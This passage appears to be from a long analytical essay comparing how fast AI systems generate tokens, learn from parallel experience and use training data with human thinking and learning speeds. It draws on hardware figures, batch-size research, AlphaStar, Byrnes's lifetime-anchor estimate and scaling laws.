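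The central forecast came true several years early. Vercel passes developers' requests on to AI providers, and its page *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 84 tokens per second on live traffic for the faster version of that model, which dates from September 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Smaller models can run even faster. KDnuggets' *Top 5 Super Fast LLM API Providers* reports that OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B reaches 242 tokens per second at the hosting company Baseten and up to 3,115 at Cerebras, which makes specialised chips.

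| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of Steinhardt's human speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Fast) | 84 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120B at Baseten | 242 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 89 |
| gpt-oss-120B at Cerebras | up to 3,115 | 370 |

The Ultrafast service also runs on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras (2026) gives the same reason as Erdil for the limits of ordinary chips: each extra chip adds to the time spent exchanging results, until adding hardware slows the model down. Its own chip is an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many separate chips. The wafer has 900,000 processing cores with 44 billion bytes of memory next to them, and the cores can fetch 21,000 trillion bytes per second, over 6,000 times as much as an H100. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras puts different layers on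 different wafers, and only the list of numbers for the current token has to travel between them. Cerebras reports that the service uses the same parameters at the same precision as the standard one, so the extra speed doesn't come from a weaker model.

Steinhardt's 125 therefore looks about right for a leading model at its fastest, but for a different reason. In Erdil's model, even with speculative decoding, H100s reach at most 106 to 215 tokens per second for the five LLMs compared, or 13 to 25 times human speed. The rest of the gain required a different kind of chip, which is becoming more common. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that NVIDIA has put a system based on Groq's designs into production. In December 2026, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced that they would combine their hardware to run AI agents.

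Prices are only a rough guide to what speed costs a company, and can't confirm the *k*² rule, because they also depend on what customers will pay. Willison (2025) reported that in August 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot offered one of its models at four times the speed for twice the price, which matches the rule exactly. But this was a launch discount, and the price was due to rise to four times the original a month later. The fast version of GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much as the standard version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

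Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does. In Cerebras's own tests, the Ultrafast service finished professional tasks, such as work on legal and financial documents, 5.6 times faster than the standard service. It answered hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. If token generation really was 14 times faster in these tests, Amdahl's law implies that it took up about 88% of the standard service's time on the professional tasks, and that the other 12% went to things like running software tools. Even infinitely fast token generation would then make those tasks only about nine times faster.

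### How much faster could it get?

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the writer Gwern, starts from a demonstration in which a Cerebras machine wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens per second, and lists ten ways to cut the time further. Several reduce the number of steps. Developers could design a very terse programming language for LLMs, with a huge vocabulary, so that a whole program takes a handful of tokens. They could train the model to reason in fewer words, or without words in a few forward passes. A system could also start several short attempts at once and keep the best, or plan for a user's likely replies before they arrive.

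Other items on the list would shorten each step. Engineers could merge layers, remove parameters that contribute little, or run the chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling. They could also build a single model's parameters permanently into a chip. More radically, they could retrain the model into a network of logic gates with no layers, or compute with light instead of electronics. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if all of this together cut the 1.5 seconds to 10 milliseconds, about the time a virtual reality headset takes to draw a new image.

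This is a guess about the combined effect of several untested improvements, some of which conflict with each other. A smaller model with fewer layers is usually worse, and a model with its parameters fixed in the circuitry can't learn. Some of the largest time savings would therefore apply only after training and wouldn't shorten it.

In the comments under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips went further and imagined a machine with a separate multiplier for every parameter. An H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion parameters would need 310,000 times as much silicon. The engineer estimated that it could run one or two million times faster than a brain. Erdil objected that a machine with a million billion multipliers, closer to the scale of the brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to cross a kilometre,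 so no signal could keep the whole machine in step more than about 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that one would divide the machine into about 10,000 chips, each with its own clock. Erdil pointed out that messages between the chips would still take as long, which seems right. A machine this large could still be very fast by human standards, but these delays would keep it from working as fast as its clocks run.

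### Is a token a thought?

Words per minute, which all these comparisons use, is a poor measure of thinking. Current LLMs often write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and customers can set GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from "low" to "max". At 84 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take about four minutes. That is slow for a question a person can answer at a glance, but very fast for one that would take a person a week. Epoch AI notes that 10 tokens per second used to be good enough because it roughly matched human reading speed. That standard is now obsolete because nobody reads the long reasoning as the model writes it.

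Speed also trades off against quality. In replies to commenters, Erdil said that GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, but that GPT-4 "thinks faster" on hard tasks. A program that picks tokens at random would be faster than either. One commenter calculated that 50 tokens per second is 18,000 lines of code per hour, perhaps a hundred times what a human programmer writes, but added that most of what the LLMs of early 2024 could produce at that rate was routine. Erdil agreed that AI can think faster than people, though not ten million times faster. He argued that the systems of the time did not think faster than people once the quality of their thinking was taken into account.

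Another commenter suggested timing people and machines on the hardest tasks that both can do, and thought that the LLMs of the time were ten to a hundred times faster than people by this measure. But a machine that can do a task won't always do it faster. Erdil's counterexample was chess in 1997, when the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion. Programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they got far more time per move. The first AGI might also need more time than people if it has to search through many possibilities to reach human quality. In that case v could start below 1, however many tokens per second the AGI produced.

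Erdil prefers to compare total computation. On a common estimate, a brain does the equivalent of a million billion operations per second, about as many as an H100, but uses 20 watts instead of 700. A forward pass of a leading LLM in 2024 took between 100 billion and a trillion operations, so a computer matching the brain's estimated rate could have run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. By this standard, the LLM uses less computation per word than a person but isn't faster. Erdil would say that AI had overtaken human thought in an important sense once the world's AI systems together did far more operations per second than all eight billion people.

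One objection in the thread was that the estimate for the brain counts internal activity, and a machine might get the same results with much less of it. A more basic objection, as a commenter put it, is that serial speed accelerates history in a way that throughput does not. Discoveries can depend on each other, like the clerks' forms. If a field needs a thousand ideas in sequence and each takes a month of thought at human speed, a million copies at human speed would take 83 years, while a single copy at a hundred times human speed would take ten months.

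Throughput should help somewhat even here, because a million copies can try a million approaches and the luckiest one may find the idea in a week. Gwern makes a similar point that running ten copies of a small model and picking the best answer can match a much larger and slower model. How much this helps depends on whether finding an idea is more like searching a large space or following a long argument, and we can't learn which from tokens per second. Similarly, how much throughput can speed up training depends on how much of the learning has to happen in order.

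The speeds above are for writing, and LLMs read much faster than they write. When a text already exists, the model can process all of its tokens in parallel in one pass. By Erdil's formulas, a model with 70 billion parameters running on eight H100s at half their peak rate would read a 100,000-word book in about ten seconds. A person reading at a quarter of a second per word needs about seven hours. The time per token therefore hardly limits how fast an LLM can learn from existing text. It becomes a limit when the model has to learn from its own attempts, because it must write each attempt one token at a time.

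## Learning from many experiences at once

A person has one body and one stream of experience. A child can't spend the same morning at the piano and in a chemistry lesson, or be copied, sent to both and merged again in the evening. A neural network, however, can learn from thousands or millions of examples in a single update, so training can be fast even if no copy of the network thinks faster than a person. In the training-time formula, learning in parallel raises p, the effective number of copies, rather than v. How high p can go depends on how much the experiences overlap and how much of the learning has to happen in order.

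### One update from thousands of examples

Training aims to reduce a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. For each example, a computer calculates the gradient, which lists how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Many chips hold identical copies of the network and divide a batch of examples among them. Each chip works out the gradients for its own share, and the chips average their results into one update that every copy applies, so the copies stay identical and all learn from the whole batch. If the computer updated the network after every example instead, each example would have to wait for the one before.

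A model learns little about English in general from one sentence about trucks, but averaging the gradients from many sentences helps because their errors partly cancel out. Once the average is close to the true gradient, further examples add almost nothing.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly where the gains stop. They call the quantity that matters the gradient noise scale. In its simple form, it is

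**noise scale = (variance of the gradient between examples, summed over all parameters) / (squared length of the true gradient)**

Suppose the noise scale is 1,000. With a batch of ten, the typical error in the average is ten times as large as the gradient. With a batch of 1,000, the error is about as large as the gradient, and with 100,000 it is a tenth as large. McCandlish and colleagues predicted that training would speed up almost in proportion to the batch size until the batch reached the noise scale, and very little after that.

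For a whole training run, they define a critical batch size. Let S_min be the smallest number of updates that can bring the network to a given level, however large the batches. Let E_min be the smallest number of examples that can do it, however many updates that takes. The critical batch size B_crit is E_min / S_min, and their equation implies that a run with batches of size B needs

**S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)**

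updates. If B equals B_crit, the run takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

This also gives a value for p. If every copy contributes one example to each update, then B copies need fewer updates than a single copy by a factor of

**p = (1 + B_crit) / (1 + B_crit / B)**

The table shows the result for a critical batch size of 1,000.

| Copies | Effective copies, p |
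|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 910 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The first hundred copies are nearly all useful. Going from ten thousand to a million raises p by only a tenth.

### How large the critical batch gets

McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on a range of tasks with many different batch sizes. The critical batch size was about 20 for a network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, and at least 10 million for the five-against-five version of the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size typically grew by a factor of ten or more during a training run.

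OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) explains this growth with the example of a network that learns to recognise images. It first learns edges and textures, which appear in nearly every picture, so it needs only a few pictures at a time. Later it learns about cats and dogs, and can use many more pictures at once before the extra ones become redundant. Harder tasks also allowed larger batches, which is a good sign for training AGI quickly. A commenter under Byrnes's 2021 essay concluded that a system learning from text, video and many games could probably use as much parallel hardware as its developers owned.

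The noise scale is a poor guide for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They took partly trained models, continued each with several batch sizes for two billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. For models with one billion and seven billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off during training at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, because it rests on assumptions that don't hold for language models, including a simpler update rule than the one developers use. Merrill and colleagues then trained a model with small batches first and larger ones later. It needed 43% fewer updates than the original run and ended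 up slightly better.

Models that train on more data can use larger batches. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* describes experiments on models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes the formula that came out of them for a 302-million-parameter model, where D is the number of training tokens:

**B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens**

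With 100 billion tokens, the critical batch is about 3.4 million tokens, so the run takes about 30,000 updates. With 10 trillion tokens, closer to what large models use, the batch is about 30 million tokens and the run takes 340,000 updates. A hundred times as much data needs about 11 times as many updates in a row. This stretches the formula far beyond the models it came from, but if it holds, the chain of updates is still fairly short, taking about four days at one second per update.

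*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) suggests that batches can be at least this large. In it, a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached nearly the same loss with batches of 2 million tokens as with batches of 256,000, using about 5,000 updates instead of about 40,000. The formula gives a critical batch of 1.2 million tokens.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the 2018 theory fails under a now common training schedule, which keeps the size of the updates steady for most of the run and shrinks it at the end. Beyond a certain point, runs with larger batches needed less data than runs with smaller ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a replacement in which the number of updates and the batch size affect the loss separately. The p formula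 above is therefore only a rough guide for the newest models.

### AlphaStar's 13,300 years of practice

AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, illustrates how much experience a system can gather in parallel. It plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

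AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, or roughly 18 years of play at about ten minutes per game. This training made it better than 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then had 12 networks play against each other, and against saved earlier versions, for 44 days. After 27 days the three main networks, one for each of the game's races, were in the top 0.5% of players. By the end they ranked above 99.8% of players.

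Vinyals and colleagues don't give the total amount of practice, but their figures are enough to estimate it. Each of the 12 networks learned from about 50,000 steps of play per second and used every step twice, so it received about 25,000 new steps. A step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average. Together, the networks therefore got through

**12 × 25,000 × 0.369 ≈ 110,000 seconds of play per second**

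which adds up to about 13,300 years in 44 days, or 1,100 years for each network.

The whole gain came from playing many games at once. Each network had 16,000 games running at any moment, for a total of 192,000. To produce 110,000 seconds of play per second, each game only had to run at a little over half its normal speed, so v in the formula was below 1.

Other accounts give much lower totals. Fortune (2019) reported 200 human years over the 44 days, and Rock Paper Shotgun attributes about the same number to Vinyals. But if 200 years were spread over 192,000 simultaneous games, each game would have run at less than 1% of normal speed. The number may come from an earlier version of the program. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported that each network in that version had experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days. The estimate of 13,300 years fits the published details of the final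 system much better.

More games would not have helped if they had all been alike. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the final version, describes how a program that only plays against itself can keep relearning strategies it has forgotten. In rock-paper-scissors, it would learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, forgetting each lesson as it learned the next. DeepMind therefore trained some networks only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The main networks also played half their games against past opponents, chosen mostly from those that were still hard to beat. A simpler scheme that drew past opponents at random wasted many games on players the network already beat almost every time.

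As a result, the main networks mostly improved steadily. Across all the versions saved during training, Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one weakness-finder, but only about 200 that involved main networks alone.

### A 30-year education in 140 days

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes used AlphaStar to estimate how long a brain-like algorithm would take to train. Cotra estimated that simulating a brain from birth to age 30 takes about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP, which Byrnes says took 14 days. Ten times as much computation at the same rate would take 140 days, so the algorithm would go through 30 years of experience about 80 times as fast as a person. Byrnes expected better technology and larger budgets to shorten the training time further.

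The 14 days come from the January version of AlphaStar. Byrnes also assumes about 400 chips, which is close to the 384 used in the 44-day run, so the estimate may mix figures from the two runs. If the 10²³ FLOP was used in the longer run, the education takes 440 days at 25 subjective seconds per second. That would hardly affect a forecast of when AGI arrives.

A bigger problem is that AlphaStar's chips played many games at once, whereas Byrnes assumed for this estimate that a brain-like learner could not merge parallel experiences. Without merging, a single learner would have to live through all 30 years at 80 times human speed. The developers would have to divide one brain among hundreds of chips, and we can't learn from AlphaStar how well that works. Byrnes does make the estimate conditional on the new algorithm being at least as easy to run in parallel as AlphaStar was.

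The brain's signal traffic suggests a much slower pace. The AI Impacts estimate described earlier, which measures this traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS), implies that the best computer of 2014 could have run a brain at between a thirtieth of normal speed and slightly above normal speed. At those speeds, a 30-year education would have taken at least 23 years and possibly more than 800. This comparison led Byrnes to consider that training might take decades.

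But the TEPS test sends messages around a random network, so on a large machine nearly all of them travel between chips. Most connections in a brain are short. If each of 400 chips simulated one small block of brain, as described earlier, Byrnes estimated that only two kinds of signal would have to leave a chip:

- Signals on long insulated fibres, at 0.3 to 6 billion per second. This assumes 160,000 km of fibre in lengths of about 5 cm.
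- Signals on short fibres that happen to cross from one chip's block into another's, at 8 to 160 billion per second.

Together they make up less than a thousandth of the brain's total traffic. AI Impacts had also noted that local connections would make the job easier, but expected the difference to be small.

Byrnes's answer depends heavily on how many fibres cross each square metre of a slice through the brain. The estimate uses 350 billion, but another method gave 6 trillion. An H100 can send about 450 billion bytes per second to the chips it is directly wired to. If it could reach the rest of the 400 chips as quickly, then at eight bytes per signal and the highest firing rate in the range, the lower count would allow about 140 times human speed and the higher count only about nine times. The 30-year education would then take 11 weeks or three and a half years. Both are well short of decades,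 although no existing machine connects 400 chips quite that well.

### Can ten copies become one?

If merging works, developers don't need to run a single learner at 80 times human speed. Byrnes imagines ten copies of an eight-year-old's mind spending an hour on separate activities. The dispute is about whether one model could hold everything they learn.

Byrnes expected a machine-learning engineer to find it almost silly to ask whether a machine could learn from many experiences at once. A single batch of training text can cover trucks, baking and hundreds of other subjects, and one network learns from all of it. He expected a biologist to call the idea science fiction, because brains never evolved to merge and there is no reason to expect that they could. People can study different subjects and then teach each other, but Byrnes doubted that this would help much with an AGI in training,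 because it would already have human textbooks and lectures.

Byrnes took an intermediate view, and was "cautiously optimistic" that 30 years of experience would fit into less than 30 years of subjective time if the activities were different enough and the copies merged and split again often enough. But Byrnes didn't know whether it would take 15 years, five or two.

One commenter objected that the biologist's answer is circular. Animals can't copy themselves or store their experiences for exact replay, so evolution could not have used merging even if the brain's learning algorithm allowed it. The commenter also argued that more evidence is better under almost any method of learning. For example, someone about to enter a maze full of deadly traps would want to watch as many people as possible go through it first.

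That seems right, but it only shows that parallel experience would be useful, not that it would make learning thousands of times faster. Another commenter pointed out that the brain learns quickly from one experience at a time, without averaging away the noise, and that nobody knows how. If a brain-like algorithm learns most of what it can from each experience, averaging has less noise to remove. The critical batch would then be smaller, and so would p. Such a learner would presumably need much less experience, so it might still finish early.

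The first commenter also cited an extreme experiment with large batches. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained a network to sort small pictures into ten categories. The usual method took 117,000 updates with batches of 128 pictures. When they used all 50,000 training pictures in every update, they got about the same accuracy, 95.7%, after 3,000 updates. With enough chips to make both kinds of update equally fast, training would take a thirty-ninth of the time.

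Training on the full dataset took about ten times as many passes over the pictures, and the researchers had to limit the size of the updates and add an extra term to the loss to make it work. An earlier study had concluded that this approach could never match small batches. The experiment also shows a limit, because the network still needed 3,000 updates in a row even though each one used the entire dataset. In this case, what the network could learn from a picture depended on what it had already learned.

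All this evidence comes from copies that merge frequently. In ordinary batch training, they combine their gradients at every update. AlphaStar's game-playing copies fetched new parameters every ten seconds, and its training method still corrected for experience from slightly outdated versions. Byrnes's ten copies run separately for an hour, each changing in that time, and batch training doesn't show that they could be combined afterwards.

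However, developers wouldn't have to wait an hour. The ten copies could send their gradients every second while one reads and another watches television. This should work for any algorithm that learns through small adjustments that a computer can add together. Today's neural networks learn this way, but we don't know whether the brain does, so the engineer's "yes" is much better supported for language models than for brain-like AGI.

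### What a million copies could learn in a day

Steinhardt applied the same idea to the large language models of 2030, crediting an argument by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In this forecast, millions of people use copies of one model. Each copy learns from its conversations, and a central server averages the updates and sends them back to all the copies. A million copies working at human speed would gain a million days of experience every day, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500 years.

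Steinhardt reached the figure of a million copies in two ways. The first was to estimate that the chips needed to train such a model could do 1.8 million years of work at human speed in the time the training takes. If training lasts 1.2 years, those chips could run 1.5 million copies at once. The second was to scale up from ChatGPT's users. There were about 13 million a day in January 2023, and Steinhardt guessed that they generated roughly 50,000 person-days of text. A service 20 times as large would reach a million.

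A million copies seems plausible, but it is less clear that they would learn 2,500 years' worth in a day. Steinhardt argued that little of their experience would be wasted, because batches of millions are routine. At 8.4 tokens per second, Steinhardt's figure for human speed, a million copies produce 17 million tokens every two seconds. That is the critical batch size Merrill and colleagues measured, so the server would have to update the model every two seconds to make good use of the experience. If it updated only once an hour, each batch would contain 30 billion tokens, about 1,800 times the critical size. The model would then take only 24 steps a day, and nearly all of the extra experience would be wasted.

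The copies would also need different experiences. Merrill and colleagues' figure comes from text on a huge range of subjects. A million users who mostly want help with emails and homework would give the model much less variety, and the thousandth request for a cover letter would teach it almost nothing. AlphaStar's developers had to choose opponents carefully to keep its games varied. They also had a clear winner at the end of every game, whereas a conversation often ends without any sign of whether the answer was good.

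But a company could assign copies of a model to learn whatever it was worst at. A thousand could practise surgery in simulation while another thousand worked through tax law. More copies can usefully take part when the model has more left to learn and the material is more varied.

That leaves learning that has to happen in order, as in Byrnes's example of multiplication before exponentiation. Current language models seem to learn surprisingly well from data that is out of order. Their training data mixes primary-school arithmetic with university textbooks, and they apparently learn more from the textbooks as they get better at the basics. But a model that learns by doing can't practise the later stages of a skill until it has reached them.

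By Amdahl's law, even a small sequential part would set a minimum learning time. If a tenth of a 20-year education has to happen in order, an unlimited number of copies learning at human speed would still need two years. Running each copy at 80 times human speed would reduce that to nine days.

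## How much experience a machine needs compared with a person

A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour gets through about 200 million of them between birth and adulthood. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), compared this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens that go into the most advanced language models. With 10 trillion tokens, a model gets 50,000 times as much language as a person. With 200 trillion, it gets a million times as much. (The difference between words and tokens hardly matters at this scale.)

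The gap extends beyond language. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work. Samuel Knoche writes in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026) that Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with the company's self-driving software. AlphaStar, as described above, practised StarCraft for about 13,300 years.

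In the formula for training time, q is the experience a machine needs divided by the experience a person needs. Knoche argues that most of the gap between the two comes from unfair comparisons. Patel considers several of the same arguments and rejects them. But even a very large q doesn't necessarily make learning slow.

### A hundred days against eighteen years

Suppose a developer trains a model on 40 trillion tokens, the most that Knoche lists for any openly available model, and the run takes 100 days. The model needs 200,000 times as much language as a person. But it takes in 4.6 million tokens per second, while a person averages about one word every three seconds over 18 years, counting sleep. The model's intake is therefore about 13 million times faster, and the formula gives

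**T = 18 × 200,000 / 13,150,000 ≈ 0.27 years**

or 100 days. The model gets through its education about 65 times faster than a person, despite needing 200,000 times as much material.

This works because a model can read existing text in parallel. If it had to gather the same experience in sequence at human speed, it would need 3.6 million years. A large q is therefore only a modest obstacle for skills a model can learn from stored data, but a prohibitive one for skills it can learn only by slow practice.

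A developer can also spread the cost of training over many users. Patel points out that nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. A company can train a model this way because it then uses that model in billions of conversations.

However, a model that finishes 40 trillion tokens in 100 days doesn't necessarily become as capable as a human adult in that time. Current models know far more facts than any person but still lack some abilities that people have. The example shows how fast a model can take in data, but not whether 200,000 times human experience would be enough for AGI.

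### What people know before they start

Someone playing a video game for the first time already knows that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. Forty people finished a simple game without instructions in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. A learning program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million. When the researchers redrew the game with unfamiliar textures, 40 new players needed 6,500 inputs, but the program needed about as many as before.

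They then built a larger game and changed its appearance or controls in various ways. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Textures hide the platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
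| Platforms and ladders all look different from each other | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual clues are gone | 20 minutes |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random and died 40 times on average instead of three. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

Hiding the visual clues therefore made people about 11 times slower, while the gap between people and the program in the small game was about 1,300-fold. The comparison is rough, because the two numbers come from different games and many people gave up on the hardest version. The players also still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves the character left. Even so, the experiment directly accounts for only a small part of the gap.

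Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, people headed straight for a princess. Reaching her ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Knoche makes the same argument about driving. A teenager's driving practice comes after nearly two decades of learning how objects and people move, so it resembles only the last stage of training. Language models also learn quickly after broad training. They can often learn a new notation from a single example, but they retain it only while the example is in their context window.

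Patel objects that even educated models need far too much data for each new skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single kind of office work, and the model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. This is the strongest reply to Knoche on this point, because both learners it compares are already educated. But Patel supports it with job advertisements and the revenue of companies that sell training data, without measuring how much data a model needs to reach a given level.

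Patel argues that people must learn most of what they know during their own lives, rather than inherit it through evolution, because the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs take up 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte for each pair.) A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

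The genome could still contain a very good method of learning. Patel suggests that evolution found the right settings and goals for learning, and Knoche points to inborn rewards such as curiosity. Even a short rule can save a lot of practice. Dubey and colleagues' program needed nearly twice as many inputs after they made similar things look different, the only visual change that slowed it. They attribute this to its type of neural network, which has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike, and that tendency takes very little code.

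### Counting what a child sees

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which a count of words leaves out. Knoche corrects a well-known estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who assumed that each fibre in the optic nerve carries 10 bytes per second. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits. Each human eye has around a million fibres, and Knoche adds only 20% for the second eye because both see nearly the same scene:

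1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 = 12 million bits per second

At this rate, a child takes in about 300 terabytes over the roughly 200 million seconds they are awake before age 12. The model's 40 trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, or about 20 counting only the information a reader couldn't have predicted. So the child has received 4 to 15 times as much data as the model, rather than 200,000 times less.

The abilities of blind people count against this argument. In a comment on the post, Byrnes recalled, without checking the figures, that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual and over 99.5% is either visual or auditory. Yet people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, are basically as capable as anyone else except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. If vision supplies 300 terabytes and 99% of the total, a blind child gets about 3 terabytes from all the other senses,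 which is less than the model gets from text.

Patel makes the same point about deaf people, and adds that those who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. The low word count seems doubtful for a child who grows up among fluent signers, since signing is also a language, but the argument about vision doesn't depend on that figure.

Most of what the eyes send is also repetitive. Gwern's example, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, is sitting in a room and staring at a computer screen. Attempts to measure an image's content usually put it at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel estimates that all sensory data up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still be at least a hundred times less than 40 trillion. Sensory data probably helps, but counting bits greatly overstates how much.

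Gwern also doubts that being able to choose what to learn explains why children learn faster. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a new game they seem to act largely at random. Having a body doesn't explain much so far either. Training on robot data has not made models better at other tasks, while robots have gained a lot from models trained on text.

### Practice inside a learned simulation

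A machine can get more from each real experience by using it to build a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. It can then plan or practise inside the model. Knoche thinks the brain does something similar, and that today's language models need more experience than people partly because their training leaves this out.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a program of this kind on 26 old Atari games, with only about two hours of play for each. The program learns to predict the next state of the game and the reward, searches through possible actions before choosing one, and goes back over old experience as its predictions improve. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

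These averages hide large differences between games. The program beat the human score in 15 games and lost in 11, sometimes very badly.

| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 30 | 0 |

As Knoche notes, the program does best in games that call for quick reactions and give frequent rewards. It does worst in games where rewards are rare or the player has to explore a large area, which is where a person's general knowledge should help most. Still, two hours is an amount of practice a person might do, so a program that starts with no prior knowledge doesn't always need thousands of times more experience than a person.

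The Dreamer programs apply the idea to Minecraft, a much more complicated game in which finding a diamond requires a long series of tasks. *DreamerV3*, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of lessons. It did so within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find one, but that excludes the time they spent learning the game.

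*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned to play Minecraft without practising in the real game. It learned a simulation of the game from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised inside that simulation. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time, but found diamonds in only 0.7% of games. An earlier program from OpenAI, which learned from 270,000 hours of video, rarely got further than making sticks. Dreamer 4 did much better with about a hundredth of the data, but 2,541 hours is still more than a year of full-time work for a person.

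Most of those recordings don't need to include the player's actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave the program all the video but only 100 hours of the matching mouse and keyboard inputs, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as it did with all the inputs. A future system might therefore learn how the world works mostly from ordinary video.

Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count as experience when comparing machines with people. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games, played 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as important. People who rehearse something in their heads aren't paying attention to the outside world, so rehearsal takes up part of their lifetime too.

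Byrnes's way of counting seems right for judging the intelligence of the learning algorithm. But training time depends heavily on whether a game is real or imagined, because computers can run thousands of imagined games at once, faster than real time, whereas a robot learning to cook has to wait for real water to boil.

### Would a large enough model need only human amounts of data?

Larger models generally learn more from each token, and brains are very large. Knoche puts the human brain at about 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), compared with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 15 times larger. The true ratio is very uncertain, because a single neuron may compute as much as a small artificial network, or much of its activity may be irrelevant to thinking.

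Patel argues that size can't explain the gap, using a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, describe how Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it in 2022 to the results of hundreds of training runs:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. This E is unrelated to the E in the formula for training time. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

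The computation for a training run is proportional to N × D. If a developer has divided it in the best possible way, then a model with 1% more parameters and 1% less data must have the same loss. The extra parameters reduce the second term by α percent, and the missing data increases the third by β percent, so

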